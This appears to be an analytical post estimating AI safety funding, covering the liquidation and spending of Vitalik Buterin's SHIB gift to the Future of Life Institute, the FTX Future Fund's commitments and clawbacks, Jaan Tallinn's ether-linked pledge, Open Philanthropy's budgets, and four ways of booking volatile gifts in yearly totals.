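Malwa reports that Buterin wrote on X on 13 March 2026 that he had expected the institute to cash out $10 million to $25 million, because SHIB traded so thinly. It got roughly $500 million instead, and CryptoRelief managed "a similar exit" from its half. This would put the total for the two charities near $1 billion.

MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* (2026), published the same day, reports that the institute and CryptoRelief together converted nearly $500 million. If they split that evenly, the institute would have received only about $250 million. The institute had not replied to a question about the donated amount from CoinDesk, the news site that published Malwa's article.

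According to its tax return, the institute's net assets rose from $2.4 million to $537.1 million during 2021, even after it spent $16.1 million. Cash donations and investment income brought in only $7.2 million, so almost everything else must have been Buterin's tokens or the proceeds from selling them.

The institute also reported a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. Since it had owned very little before the gift, nearly all of the loss probably came from selling tokens below their recorded value.

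The uncertain part is a balance sheet entry of $123.9 million for "other assets", which is where a charity would normally have put cryptocurrency on its return. It might be SHIB that the institute had not yet sold, or something that it bought with the proceeds, such as ether. The table works out the cash for both cases. (The loss and the entry are nearly equal by coincidence.)

| | "Other assets" not SHIB | "Other assets" all unsold SHIB |
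|---|---|---|
| Recorded value of tokens sold | $665.9 million | $542.0 million |
| Loss on sales | $123.6 million | $123.6 million |
| Cash received in 2021 | $542.3 million | $418.4 million |
| Cash as a share of recorded value | 81% | 77% |

Buterin's round figure of $500 million falls between the two results, so the return supports Malwa's reading that the institute raised the money alone. The figure could be a joint total only if CryptoRelief had raised about $80 million or less from a gift of similar size, which is possible but doesn't fit Buterin's remark about a similar exit.

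The "$1 billion AI policy war chest" in the headline of Malwa's article includes both halves of the gift. CryptoRelief used part of its half for medical infrastructure in India and part to support Balvi, Buterin's own research initiative. An estimate of money for AI safety should start from the institute's half only.

### Why 75% is not a sale discount

$500 million is 75% of $665.9 million, and it's tempting to conclude that the sale discount was 25%. But the institute valued the tokens on the day it received them and sold them later, so the 25% combines any sale discount with whatever the market did in between:

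cash ÷ nominal value = (average quoted price during the sale ÷ price on the valuation date) × (1 − sale discount)

The next table shows the sale discount that would produce $500 million for different movements in the quoted price.

| Average quoted price during the sale, compared with the valuation date | Implied sale discount |
|---|---|
| 25% lower | about 0% |
| 10% lower | 17% |
| unchanged | 25% |
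| 25% higher | 40% |
| twice as high | 62% |

Any of these rows could be right, because the tax return covers a whole calendar year and neither it nor the reports of Buterin's post give a day or month for the sales. The return does suggest that the institute had sold most of the tokens by 31 December 2021. The institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 list only $28,400 of digital assets at the end of that year, so by then it had sold or passed on nearly all of the tokens.

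The blockchain would help here too, although a transfer from the institute's wallet to an exchange shows only the earliest date on which a sale could have happened. Trading volumes would narrow the range further. Under the square-root rule, an average discount of 25% means the price has fallen by about 38% by the end of the sale. With daily volatility of 15%, that corresponds to selling about 13 days' volume if the constant Y is 0.69, or about 6 days' if Y is 1.

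Buterin's expectation of $10 million to $25 million amounted to a discount of 96% to 98%. That makes some sense if he had in mind a sale through an automated trading pool, where a seller can't take out more of the other currency than the pool holds. If a pool held $26 million of ether, for example, selling $666 million of SHIB into it would bring in only about $25 million. It is unclear whether he made such a calculation, and he was recalling his expectation five years later.

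The institute raised 20 to 50 times as much as the donor expected, probably because it could use several exchanges, didn't have to sell everything at once, and held a coin famous enough to keep attracting new buyers. In 2021 a CryptoRelief spokesperson had told Fortune to expect "a sizeable chunk" of the $1.2 billion, which turned out to be a better forecast than the donor's. Anyone valuing a thinly traded token before it is sold should therefore treat even the donor's own guess as weak evidence.

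### Losses after the sale

In 2022 the institute lost another $150.8 million on its investments, or 28% of the net assets it had at the start of the year. ProPublica's figures include a $90.0 million loss on asset sales, which leaves $60.8 million of unrealised losses on assets the institute had not sold.

If the $123.9 million of "other assets" was SHIB, some of the 2022 loss came from selling the tokens. The rest was an ordinary investment loss, unrelated to how well the institute sold its tokens, but it still reduced what the gift could pay for. Subtracting both years' losses from $665.9 million leaves $391.5 million, or 59% of the recorded value.

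A fair liquidated value for the gift in 2021 is $500 million, but losses in 2022 reduced the amount available to spend to about $390 million. Projections of spending from the gift should start from the lower figure, and assessments of how well a charity can sell a meme coin should use the higher one.

### Endowments and a donor-advised fund

The institute made $13.5 million of grants in 2021. Intellispect lists $3.25 million for the Improve the News Foundation, to build "truth-finding tools", and $120,000 for the Future Society, to work on the European Union's AI Act. Another $10 million went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs many donor-advised funds. The grant's stated purpose was charitable work in support of the institute's mission, with no project named. The money probably went into a donor-advised fund, in which case researchers may have received it years later or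 may not have received it yet.

In 2022 grants jumped to $372.7 million. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile that copies grants from the institute's returns, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation. Both are related organisations of the institute. (The Lightcone Foundation is not Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong.)

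Kindora wrongly dates these grants to 2025. Cause IQ shows the Future of Life Foundation receiving the same $25,025,000 in the year ending December 2022, and Siviq lists $163.3 million of revenue for the Lightcone Foundation in 2022. Sites that collect tax returns can date a grant years after the money moved, so it's worth checking the recipient's own return before including a large grant in a yearly total.

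Kindora's list names no recipient for at least $165 million of the 2022 grants. The grants it dates 2025 total $207.1 million, and some of those belong to 2023 and 2024. The institute reported in the EU's transparency register, as quoted by InfluenceWatch, that it converted most of Buterin's donation to an endowment, so the unattributed money may be in another endowment or a donor-advised fund. This could be checked in Schedule I of the full 2022 return, which lists a charity's larger American grants by recipient.

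The Lightcone Foundation exists to support the Future of Life Foundation's mission, mainly through grants. In 2022 it spent $10.0 million, and its only listed grant from around that time is $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It ended the year with $147.7 million. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists a further $46.0 million of grants, which appear to cover 2023 and 2024:

- $25.3 million to the Future of Life Institute
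- $10.8 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation
- $8.0 million to the Improve the News Foundation
- $1.9 million to the Beneficial AI Foundation
- $40,000 to the Civil Liberties Foundation

More than half of this money went back to the Future of Life Institute. The two payments to the institute, of $4.25 million and $21.05 million, equal the non-cash contributions for 2023 and 2024 in its *Audited Financial Statements*. The institute's total contributions were $4,874,714 in 2023. Subtracting Lightcone's payment leaves $624,714, exactly the income that the institute declared in the EU register for that year. The same subtraction for 2024 leaves about $87,000, close to the $85,000 that it reports on its website as income from individual and new donors.

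A large non-cash contribution can therefore be an earlier gift transferred back from an endowment rather than a new gift of tokens or shares. A compiler who treated the $21.05 million as a new donation would count part of Buterin's gift twice.

### Spending year by year

The institute's returns and accounts give the following figures, in millions of dollars. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

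| Year | Contributions | Grants made | Other costs | Total expenses | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 670.5 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 372.7 | 6.3 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 10.1 | 17.4 | 5.1 |

Of the $379 million in expenses the institute reported for 2022, $187.6 million went to the two related foundations. If the $165 million without a named recipient also went into an endowment or a donor-advised fund, at most $26 million paid for work that year, including the institute's own staff and programmes. The steep fall in reported expenses after 2022 therefore does not by itself show a similar fall in spending on the institute's cause.

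The 2023 figure also needs a correction. Kindora lists a second grant to the Lightcone Foundation, of $6.5 million. The grant is too large for Lightcone's 2022 revenue and doesn't seem to fit within the institute's 2024 grants, so it almost certainly belongs to 2023. Without it, the institute's expenses that year come to $9.8 million. Lightcone also gave the institute $4.25 million in 2023.

For 2024, the best approach is to add the two organisations' expenses and subtract the transfer between them. The institute spent $17.4 million and Lightcone spent $34.1 million, a total of $51.5 million. Subtracting the $21.05 million that Lightcone gave the institute leaves $30.4 million. Some of Lightcone's grants to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation may still be in a donor-advised fund, and without them the total could be as low as $20 million. Figures for any spending by the Future of Life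 Foundation would have to come from its own tax return.

The yearly payout from the gift is therefore about 4% to 6% of the $500 million the institute raised. Lightcone still had $174.4 million in assets as of its latest return. That is more than it had at the end of 2022, even after $46 million of grants, so its investments must have done well.

The institute's earlier accounts for 2023 list $9.9 million in grants to charities. The audited version lists $9.2 million and records the difference of about $658,000 as "contracts and awards". Total expenses barely changed, so they are the safer figure to use.

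### How much of it is for AI safety

Buterin's main complaint in March 2026 was that the institute had turned to cultural and political campaigning after showing him a plan that covered all the major risks. He says the institute justifies the change by citing the speed of AI progress and the lobbying budgets of AI companies. This disagreement affects the share of the gift counted as AI safety funding, but not the gift's size. Someone who counts AI policy advocacy as safety work will include more of the institute's recent spending than someone who counts only research.

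Malwa also writes that the institute "is now deploying hundreds of millions of dollars". Apart from the transfers of 2022, no return up to 2024 shows spending at that rate. The institute spent $1.9 million on marketing and communication in 2024, about double the year before, and its entire payroll was $3.6 million. Its spending may have risen sharply since, but the returns for 2025 and 2026 would have to show a more than tenfold increase to justify the phrase.

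Kindora's list allows a rough estimate of the share of the institute's outside grants that goes to AI. The grants it dates 2025 total $12.9 million, excluding transfers to Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation. About $2.8 million of that, or 22%, is plainly for AI, including $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. Another $2.5 million went through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to a mixed group of projects, some on AI and at least one on nuclear war. Counting all of that as AI raises the share to 41%.

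The largest part of the remainder is $5.1 million for the Improve the News Foundation. About $1.3 million went to conserving biodiversity, which is not AI safety. This list covers only a small part of the money. The institute's own programmes, which cost more than its outside grants in 2024, probably focus more on AI, but its accounts don't divide them by cause. Applying a cause share of 100% to all the money from Buterin's tokens would still overstate the total, and by more than the disputed sale discount is likely to change it.

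## Donors whose budgets rise and fall with market prices

Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu tokens outright, so their price stopped affecting the value of the gift once the institute had sold them. Most large donors keep their tokens and shares and decide each year how much to give, so a fall in price can reduce their grants for years. How much the grants shrink depends on the donor's budget rule, the written or unwritten method for setting each year's giving from the value of the assets.

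Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the exchange FTX, announced large sums with no apparent rule for setting the amounts. Jaan Tallinn published a formula and reported every year how his giving compared with it. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), adjusted their giving plans as their shares fell.

### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022, FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* set out a plan to distribute at least $100 million that year and stated that the fund could "in principle" deploy up to $1 billion. The fund's areas of interest included the safe development of AI, pandemics and better institutions.

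Bankman-Fried's wealth made the upper figure look plausible. Wang (2022), in *Giant crypto exchange founder Sam Bankman-Fried promises to give away most of...*, reported in June that he had signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth during their lifetimes or in their wills. Forbes put his fortune at $21 billion, so the pledge had a nominal value of at least $10.5 billion. Much of that fortune was his stake in FTX and tokens tied to it. The value of his assets and the chance that he would keep the pledge therefore both depended on FTX, and an estimator who treated them as separate risks would have been far too confident.

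*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022), the fund's account of its first months, shows how much smaller its commitments were. The fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and expected to make another $25 million soon. It had also set aside more than $100 million for over 100 "regrantors", people with their own budgets whose recommendations the fund approved by default. These budgets are closer to pledges than to grants, because someone else still had to distribute the money. The regrantors had used only about $31 million, and more than half of them had made no grants.

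AI received $20 million of the fund's $132 million, or 15%. The share varied a lot between programmes. Regrantors put $11 million of their $31 million into AI, or 35%, and an open call for applications put in $5 million of $27 million, or 19%. That leaves about $4 million of the $73 million that the fund's staff granted directly, or 5%. An estimate based only on the regrants, which were the most numerous, would have been more than double the overall share. The 15% may be somewhat low, because the fund had a separate category for effective altruism ($34 million) that probably included some AI safety work, and it gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy to pass on as grants. The $132 million also includes some investments, such as $1 million in a company that runs a prediction market, which don't belong in a total of grants.

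The FTX Future Fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022, according to Fortune (2022). ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) gives the same figure for grants made by staff and adds more than $50 million from regrantors. ChainCatcher is a crypto news digest and not an ideal source, but its higher total is probably right, since the fund listed grants and regrants on separate public pages and Fortune could easily have counted only the first.

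FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund's team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. Large grants were often paid in instalments, so a recipient could receive part of the money and lose the rest. Fortune reported a case outside AI safety in which the news organisation ProPublica learned that payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold because Building a Stronger Future, another charitable vehicle of the Bankman-Fried family, was reviewing its finances.

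The amount the Future Fund had paid by then is less certain than the amount it had promised. Estimates from late 2022 were about $90 million to $100 million, or a little under half of the $210 million.

Some of the money had to be returned. A bankruptcy estate, which gathers a failed company's assets to pay its creditors, can sometimes reclaim payments made before the collapse. According to the *FTX Examiner Report*, the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. One of the largest was Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects. Its *EV updates* reports a repayment of $26,786,503, everything it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. Part of this came from other donors, who had agreed to this use of their gifts. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the deadline for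 new claims against grantees passed in November 2024. Grantees that the estate had not sued by then, and that had not agreed to extend the deadline, should be safe.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Most the fund said it could deploy in 2022 | $1,000 million |
| Least it planned to distribute in 2022 | $100 million |
| Grants and investments by mid-2022 | $132 million |
| Commitments by 1 September 2022 | about $210 million |
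| Paid before the collapse | perhaps $90–100 million |
| Recovered by the estate from all FTX-funded non-profits | about $70 million |

The last row covers donations from the whole FTX group, which also gave through channels other than the Future Fund, so it is not a subset of the row above it. Subtracting $70 million from $95 million would therefore understate what Future Fund grantees kept.

A 15% share for AI would be $150 million of the $1 billion, about $32 million of the commitments and about $14 million of the payments. The fund passed its $100 million minimum in commitments and may have come close to it in payments. The $1 billion was what the fund could spend if it found enough good projects, so treating it as a budget would have been wrong even if FTX had survived.

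### What the estate's Anthropic stake would be worth

FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. In 2024 the estate sold the stake, then just under 8% of the company, in two parts for about $884 million and $452 million. The total, roughly $1.34 billion, was 2.7 times the purchase price. The money went towards paying creditors, and none of it was philanthropy.

Anthropic's shares then rose enormously. Multiplying 8% by the company's market value when it listed in November 2026 overstates what the stake would have been worth, because Anthropic issued many new shares after 2024 and each issue reduced the percentage that an old share represented. For example, a funding round that raises $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion gives the new investors 7.9% and reduces an 8% stake to 7.4%. Issuing shares to staff has the same effect.

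If all the share issues since the sale diluted the stake by 30%, it would have been about 5.5% of the company at the listing. If the listing price valued the company at $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $55 billion, or about 40 times what the estate received. With 20% dilution it would be worth $63 billion, and with 40%, $47 billion.

Counting shares avoids having to guess at dilution. The estate sold at about $30 a share, which implies around 45 million shares. Multiplying that number, adjusted for any share splits since 2024, by the listing price gives the value.

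None of these sums measures what AI safety lost, because FTX bought the shares as an investment, Bankman-Fried never assigned them to any cause, and the Future Fund spent only 15% of its money on AI. The sale does show how a forced seller can miss most of a price rise. Creditors needed cash in 2024, so the estate could not wait two more years.

### Tallinn's commitment in ether

Tallinn's budget rule is the clearest of the three. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* covers 2020 to 2024, and his yearly reports give the formula as 20,000 times the year's lowest ether price in dollars. He measured his performance in "endpoint grants", which go to the organisations that do the work rather than to other grantmakers.

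The figures for 2021 to 2024 come from Tallinn's reports. The 2020 price and commitment are inferred, because in *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* he says only that he gave $4.3 million and beat his minimum "by about 2x".

| Year | Lowest ether price | Commitment | Endpoint grants | Grants ÷ commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $108 | about $2.2 million | $4.3 million | about 2 |
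| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million | 1.5 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9 million | $23 million | 1.2 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million | 1.8 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42.0 million | $51 million | 1.2 |

Tallinn exceeded the commitment every year. Over the four years with exact figures, he promised $100 million and gave $140 million. Forecasts based on the commitment would have underestimated his giving by 14% to 46% each year.

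The rule was cautious because it used the lowest price of the year. In November 2021 ether traded above $4,800, so 20,000 ether were worth about $96 million, but the commitment for that year was $14.4 million. The lowest price so far in a year can only fall as the year goes on. On any given day, then, the current price times 20,000 is a ceiling on that year's commitment, and nobody knows the final number until 31 December. At the start of 2022 the ceiling was about $74 million, with ether near $3,700. By June the price had dropped below $1,000 and the commitment had fallen to $19.9 million. (Ether briefly traded under $900 that month, so Tallinn seems to have used daily closing prices. The choice was worth about $2 million.)

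He gave $22 million in 2021, when ether peaked, and $23 million in 2022, when it lost about two-thirds of its value. In 2023 his giving almost doubled, although ether's lowest price rose by only a fifth. Between 2021 and 2024 the lowest price rose 2.9-fold and his grants 2.3-fold. These four data points are few, but they suggest that his budget follows the price of ether over several years rather than from year to year.

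The price of ether affected Tallinn's plans beyond the formula. In 2021 he had a "substantial charitable project" under way that his totals left out. He wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* that he might report it later, and probably would if the price of ether held, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds could not handle such an amount on their own. Ether then lost most of its value, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* does not mention the project.

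The yearly totals also differ slightly in what they count. The 2021 total includes $1.9 million to organisations that make their own grants, the 2022 and 2023 totals include overhead, and the 2024 total leaves out $2.0 million for administration and software. These differences do not change whether he met his commitment, but a compiler who wants comparable years should use $20.1 million for 2021, $22.9 million for 2022, $43.2 million for 2023 (from *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*) and $51 million for 2024.

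The commitment ended with 2024. Tallinn said in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his philanthropy would continue. He had made over $4 million of endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025 and pledged at least $10 million to that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A commenter asked whether he had a plan for giving the rest away, given how soon he expects powerful AI. He replied that he didn't, because his timelines were too uncertain. Estimators therefore have no formula or end date for his giving after 2024.

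The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists amounts totaling $34.3 million, more than three times the pledged minimum of $10 million. It warns that some recommendations may not become grants if they are difficult for Tallinn to complete.

Tallinn does not seem to have given less after his commitment lapsed, based on a rough check that applies the old formula to 2025. *Current price of Ethereum for April 22, 2026* (Hostetler, 2026) gives a price of $2,403.78 that morning, up about $648 in a year, so ether was worth about $1,756 in April 2025. The formula would therefore have committed him to at most $35 million for 2025, and the fund's round alone nearly reached that amount.

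For 2026 the formula gives a ceiling of $48 million at the April price. A budget prepared in late 2026 should use the year's lowest price instead. Each $100 change in the price moves the ceiling by $2 million. The April price was $98.74 higher than the previous day's, which added almost as much to the value of 20,000 ether as Tallinn had committed for all of 2020.

### Open Philanthropy and the fall in technology shares

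Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, now Meta, and later the software company Asana. He and his wife, Tuna, have long been the main funders of Open Philanthropy. Much of their wealth was in listed technology shares, so it could be priced reliably every day, but Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value during 2022.

The clearest evidence of the effect comes from outside AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave $300 million in 2021 to charities recommended by GiveWell, and that autumn it projected an increase of $200 million for 2022. It settled on $350 million, 30% less than the projected $500 million, and attributed the smaller increase to "reductions in our asset base" (*Update on our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2022*). It did so even though GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million of sufficiently good opportunities, about 40% more than the $430 million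 Open Philanthropy had expected.

The total rose by $50 million between 2021 and 2022 despite the fall in share prices. Because the budget was already growing quickly, the fall made it grow less than planned rather than shrink. Measuring that loss requires the original plan, and few funders publish plans in enough detail.

Open Philanthropy paused new longtermist grants in November 2022. These grants aim to improve the distant future and included its AI safety funding. Longterm Wiki attributes the pause to the collapse of FTX and the decline in Meta's shares. Before lifting it, staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months and estimated what they could sustainably spend each year over the next 20 to 50 years. They then resumed with a higher bar, so some projects they would have funded in 2021 no longer qualified. Longterm Wiki's summary is short and seems to be machine-written,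 so Open Philanthropy's own announcement is a better source for details.

Estimating spending over a fixed horizon is a budget rule too, and it can be written down. If assets A earn a return r after inflation, and the donor wants to spend the same real amount at the end of each year until nothing is left after N years, the yearly amount is:

spending = A × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−N)

With a 5% return, the annual amount is 8.0% of assets for a 20-year horizon and 5.5% for a 50-year one. With no return, it is 5% and 2%. A donor with $10 billion could therefore justify spending anything from $200 million to $800 million a year, depending on the horizon and the return. The amount is proportional to assets, so if assets halve, it also halves when the staff next repeat the calculation. Spending need not change between reviews.

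Open Philanthropy's total giving did not fall, even though the share price of its main donors' largest holding had dropped by almost two-thirds. It gave about $650 million in 2022 and planned to give $700 million in 2023. By then its AI teams were also short of staff, and in September 2023 only one grantmaker was working mainly on technical safety research. Low spending on AI safety in that period could reflect a lack of staff to assess grants, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to the share price.

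Meta's shares roughly tripled in 2023 and passed their 2021 peak early in 2024, but GiveWell had not forecast a matching recovery in its funding from Open Philanthropy. In April 2023 its median forecast was $251 million for that year, $102 million for 2024 and $71 million for 2025. Open Philanthropy had said that its work on catastrophic risks could now absorb more money, so the forecast probably reflects a change in how it divided its budget between causes as well as lower share prices. A donor's split between causes can change during a crash, and here it seems to have shifted toward AI safety.

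Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It does not publish every grant, so it is hard to say how closely its spending on AI safety has followed the recovery. Moskovitz and Tallinn also hold shares in Anthropic, so their later budgets depend less on the prices of Meta stock and ether than one would expect from 2022.

### What happens when assets halve

Suppose a donor has held $1 billion for three years and gives $50 million a year. The assets then drop to $500 million just before the start of a new year, and their price stays flat afterwards. The donor might follow any of three rules:

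- a fixed sum of $50 million a year
- 5% of the assets at the start of the year
- 5% of the average of the assets at the start of this year and the two years before

The table shows the grants in millions of dollars, taking each year's giving out of the assets before the next year starts.

| | Fixed sum | 5% of current assets | 5% of three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
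| Year 1 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 41.7 |
| Year 2 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 32.6 |
| Year 3 | 50.0 | 22.6 | 23.1 |
| Year 4 | 50.0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Total given, years 1–4 | 200.0 | 92.7 | 118.8 |
| Assets left after year 4 | 300.0 | 407.3 | 381.2 |

In the first year after the same crash, the fixed sum is not cut, a percentage of current value falls by 50%, and a percentage of average value falls by 17%. By the fourth year the two percentage rules give the same amount, so averaging only postpones the cut. The delay can still matter a great deal, since a grantee that learns in year 1 that its funding will halve by year 3 has time to find other donors. The fixed sum avoids these cuts, but it now takes 10% of the reduced assets each year instead of 5%, and if prices never recover the money will run out after ten years.

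Prices sometimes recover, as Meta's did. If the assets double during year 1, after the donor has sold enough to fund that year's grants, a donor who gives a fixed sum has $900 million at the start of year 2 and still gives $50 million. A donor who gives a percentage of current assets has $950 million and gives $47.5 million. A donor who gives a percentage of the three-year average has $917 million but gives only $40.3 million, slightly less than in year 1, because the bad year is still in the average and one good year has dropped out. A compiler who saw grants fall while the donor's wealth doubled might suspect that the donor had lost interest in the cause, but the averaging rule explains the drop.

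Giving more in the bad year also leaves the donor with less if prices recover. The fixed-sum donor gave $25 million more in year 1 than the donor who used current assets, but had $50 million less a year later, because the shares sold at the bottom would have doubled in value. The donor can't know this in advance, and if the price had halved again, selling early would have raised more than waiting.

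Tallinn's formula, a variant of the percentage rule, multiplies a fixed 20,000 ether by the lowest price of the year. For the donor in the table, 5% of the lowest value in the year of the crash would be $25 million or less, and the commitment would stay at that amount even if prices recovered by December. The formula suits a donor who wants a promise he can keep in any market and who intends to exceed it, as Tallinn did, but it gives grantees a poor forecast of his donations.

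The legal minimum payout for US private foundations protects grantees for at most a year after a crash, because it is based on a 12-month average of asset values, which falls almost as fast as the assets do.

An estimator who does not know a donor's rule can look for it by comparing several years of grants with the price of the donor's main asset, as the Tallinn table does. The comparison should include at least one year in which the price fell sharply, because all three rules produce similar grants when prices rise slowly. If there is no such year, or the donor has only recently become rich, the estimator should use a range. For a donor who gave $50 million last year and has since lost half of the assets, the range is $25 million to $50 million, without allowing for the possibility that the donor's business fails altogether.

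## Entering a volatile gift in a past year's total

A compiler of past totals has to decide when to count a volatile gift and at what amount, but doesn't have to guess what the donor will do. Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute could enter a series as $666 million in 2021, as $500 million in 2021, as payments of $6 million to $26 million a year, or as a flat $50 million a year. Each is defensible for some purpose if the compiler treats the other donors in the series the same way.

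### Four ways to book a gift

Recording a gift's nominal value in the year the charity received it shows how much wealth donors gave up for the cause that year. This takes little work because the figure is on the charity's tax return. But nobody could have spent that amount, and this method counts many years of funding in one. It also adds a value based on the price of small trades to other funders' cash grants, as if the two were equivalent.

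Recording the cash in the year of sale shows how much spending power the field gained. This is the right method for judging whether AI safety was short of money in 2021. However, the dates of sale are often private, and the series still has a spike in one year and nothing afterwards. The method also omits what happens to the cash later, such as the institute's investment losses in 2022.

Counting grants in the year they are paid shows what the people doing the work received. It comes closest to the way compilers treat funders who give cash, so it is the best choice for an estimate of yearly spending. Its main disadvantages are that a charity's tax return can appear more than a year after the money moved, and that the compiler may have to trace the money through endowments. The series also omits money donated but not yet granted, so a compiler should list unspent balances separately, as a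 stock rather than a flow.

Funders' lists usually show the year of the award, which can differ from the year of payment. For example, Open Philanthropy's $55 million grant for a Georgetown policy centre in 2019 covered five years. An estimate of the work done in 2021 would include $11 million of that grant, even though the list shows none of it in that year.

A smoothed entry spreads the gift over several years. In the simplest version, the compiler divides the liquidated value by the number of years, so $500 million over ten years is entered as $50 million a year. This shows the level of support the gift could sustain and removes spikes that are poor evidence about the field. But the compiler's choice of period is arbitrary. Over 20 years the entry would be $25 million a year, and the compiler can't determine from the tax returns which period is right. The entry also needs revising whenever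 the charity's investments do much better or worse than expected.

Smoothing works better when there is evidence about the pace of spending. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) tried to count money in the year the work took place. The Future of Life Institute had awarded a round of research grants in 2015, and the paper assumed that grantees spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later, partly because university bureaucracies take months to pass money on. On these assumptions, the field's spending doubled from $3.3 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016. Counting the grants when the institute awarded them would have moved much of that growth a year earlier. The paper based the schedule on aggregate data and warned that it would be wrong for individual grants, which is acceptable when the aim is a better total.

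### How existing estimates treat the institute and FTX

An overview of AI safety funding posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, and later extended to 2024, leaves Buterin's $665 million gift out of its yearly chart but includes $25 million of cryptocurrency for the institute under "Other". The institute's tax returns show no separate gift of that size, so the $25 million is probably part of the Shiba Inu gift, or grants the institute planned to make from it. If so, the chart counts about 4% of the gift.

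One reader of the overview suggested counting 10% of the institute's "500M+" each year, which is the smoothing method with a ten-year horizon, and estimated that this would raise the total by about half.

For FTX, the same overview counts about $32 million of AI safety grants made from February to August 2022. It leaves out later grants because the bankruptcy put them at risk of clawback, and it notes that the figure may still be too high if FTX never paid some of the grants. The cutoff is sensible, but it excludes only grants that recipients might have to return. A grant awarded in May and payable in instalments could be counted even if half of it was still unpaid.

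The most recent year-by-year estimate is *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 dataset of 323 events that runs to June of that year. It separates grants, donors' annual totals, venture capital and pledges, and uses only one series per donor to avoid double counting. It counts the institute as a grantmaker, with $39.0 million of itemised grants over all years, so Buterin's gift appears only as the institute spends it. Counting the gift by grants paid is better than leaving it out.

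The dataset's treatment of FTX is less convincing. It contrasts a "launch pledge" of about $160 million with $18.7 million "actually disbursed" and presents the gap as a warning about announced money. But the $160 million matches what the fund had awarded to all causes by September 2022, while the $18.7 million covers only AI safety. AI's 15% share of the $160 million is $24 million, so nearly all of the gap comes from this difference in scope. The $18.7 million also seems to be a sum of named grants rather than payments, since the fund itself listed $20 million of AI grants by June.

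Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, has a searchable grants database called Trace. *Announcing Trace* gave its coverage in August 2026 as $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants, including estimates, marked as such, for money that funders don't report. By November the *AI safety funder bulletin* put it at $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants. Trace is useful for finding individual grants, but its total rose by a quarter in about three months, so anyone quoting it should give the date.

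### The four methods on one series

The table starts with the two largest regular funders of AI safety in the *Genealogy*, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and adds the institute and FTX in each of the four ways. It leaves out the government programmes in the dataset, because they aren't philanthropy and some of the amounts are announced budgets. The figures for 2021 to 2024 rest on these inputs:

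- Open Philanthropy gave $81.7 million in 2021, about $46 million in 2023 and about $28 million in 2024. The $64 million for 2022 is an interpolation halfway between 2021 and 2023, and the true figure could be quite different.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $19.4 million, $18.1 million, $42.3 million and $24.0 million in the four years.
- Buterin's gift enters at $665.9 million nominal and $500 million cash, both in 2021. The smoothed column spreads the cash over ten years.
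- Payments for work from the gift are about $6 million, $26 million, $17 million and $20 million. They include the institute's own costs and leave out transfers to related foundations and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. They also leave out $165 million of 2022 grants with no named recipient.
- FTX enters in 2022, at $32 million of commitments in the nominal column and $14 million of payments in the other three.

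The table counts all of the institute's money as AI safety funding, although this overstates the amount, so that the columns differ only in how they record the gifts. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Regular funders only | Nominal, year received | Cash, year sold | Grants, year paid | Smoothed over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 101 | 767 | 601 | 107 | 151 |
| 2022 | 82 | 114 | 96 | 122 | 146 |
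| 2023 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 106 | 138 |
| 2024 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 72 | 102 |
| 2025 (new basis) | 386 | 386 | 386 | at least 393 | 436 |

The nominal and grants columns differ by a factor of seven for 2021, and they also show different trends. Between 2021 and 2022, funding falls by 85% under the nominal method and rises by 14% under the grants method. By 2024 it has fallen 93% from its 2021 level under the nominal method, 91% under the cash method, and about a third under either of the others. Somebody reading only the nominal column might conclude that donors had abandoned the field after 2021, even though the institute spent more in each of the next three years than it did in 2021.

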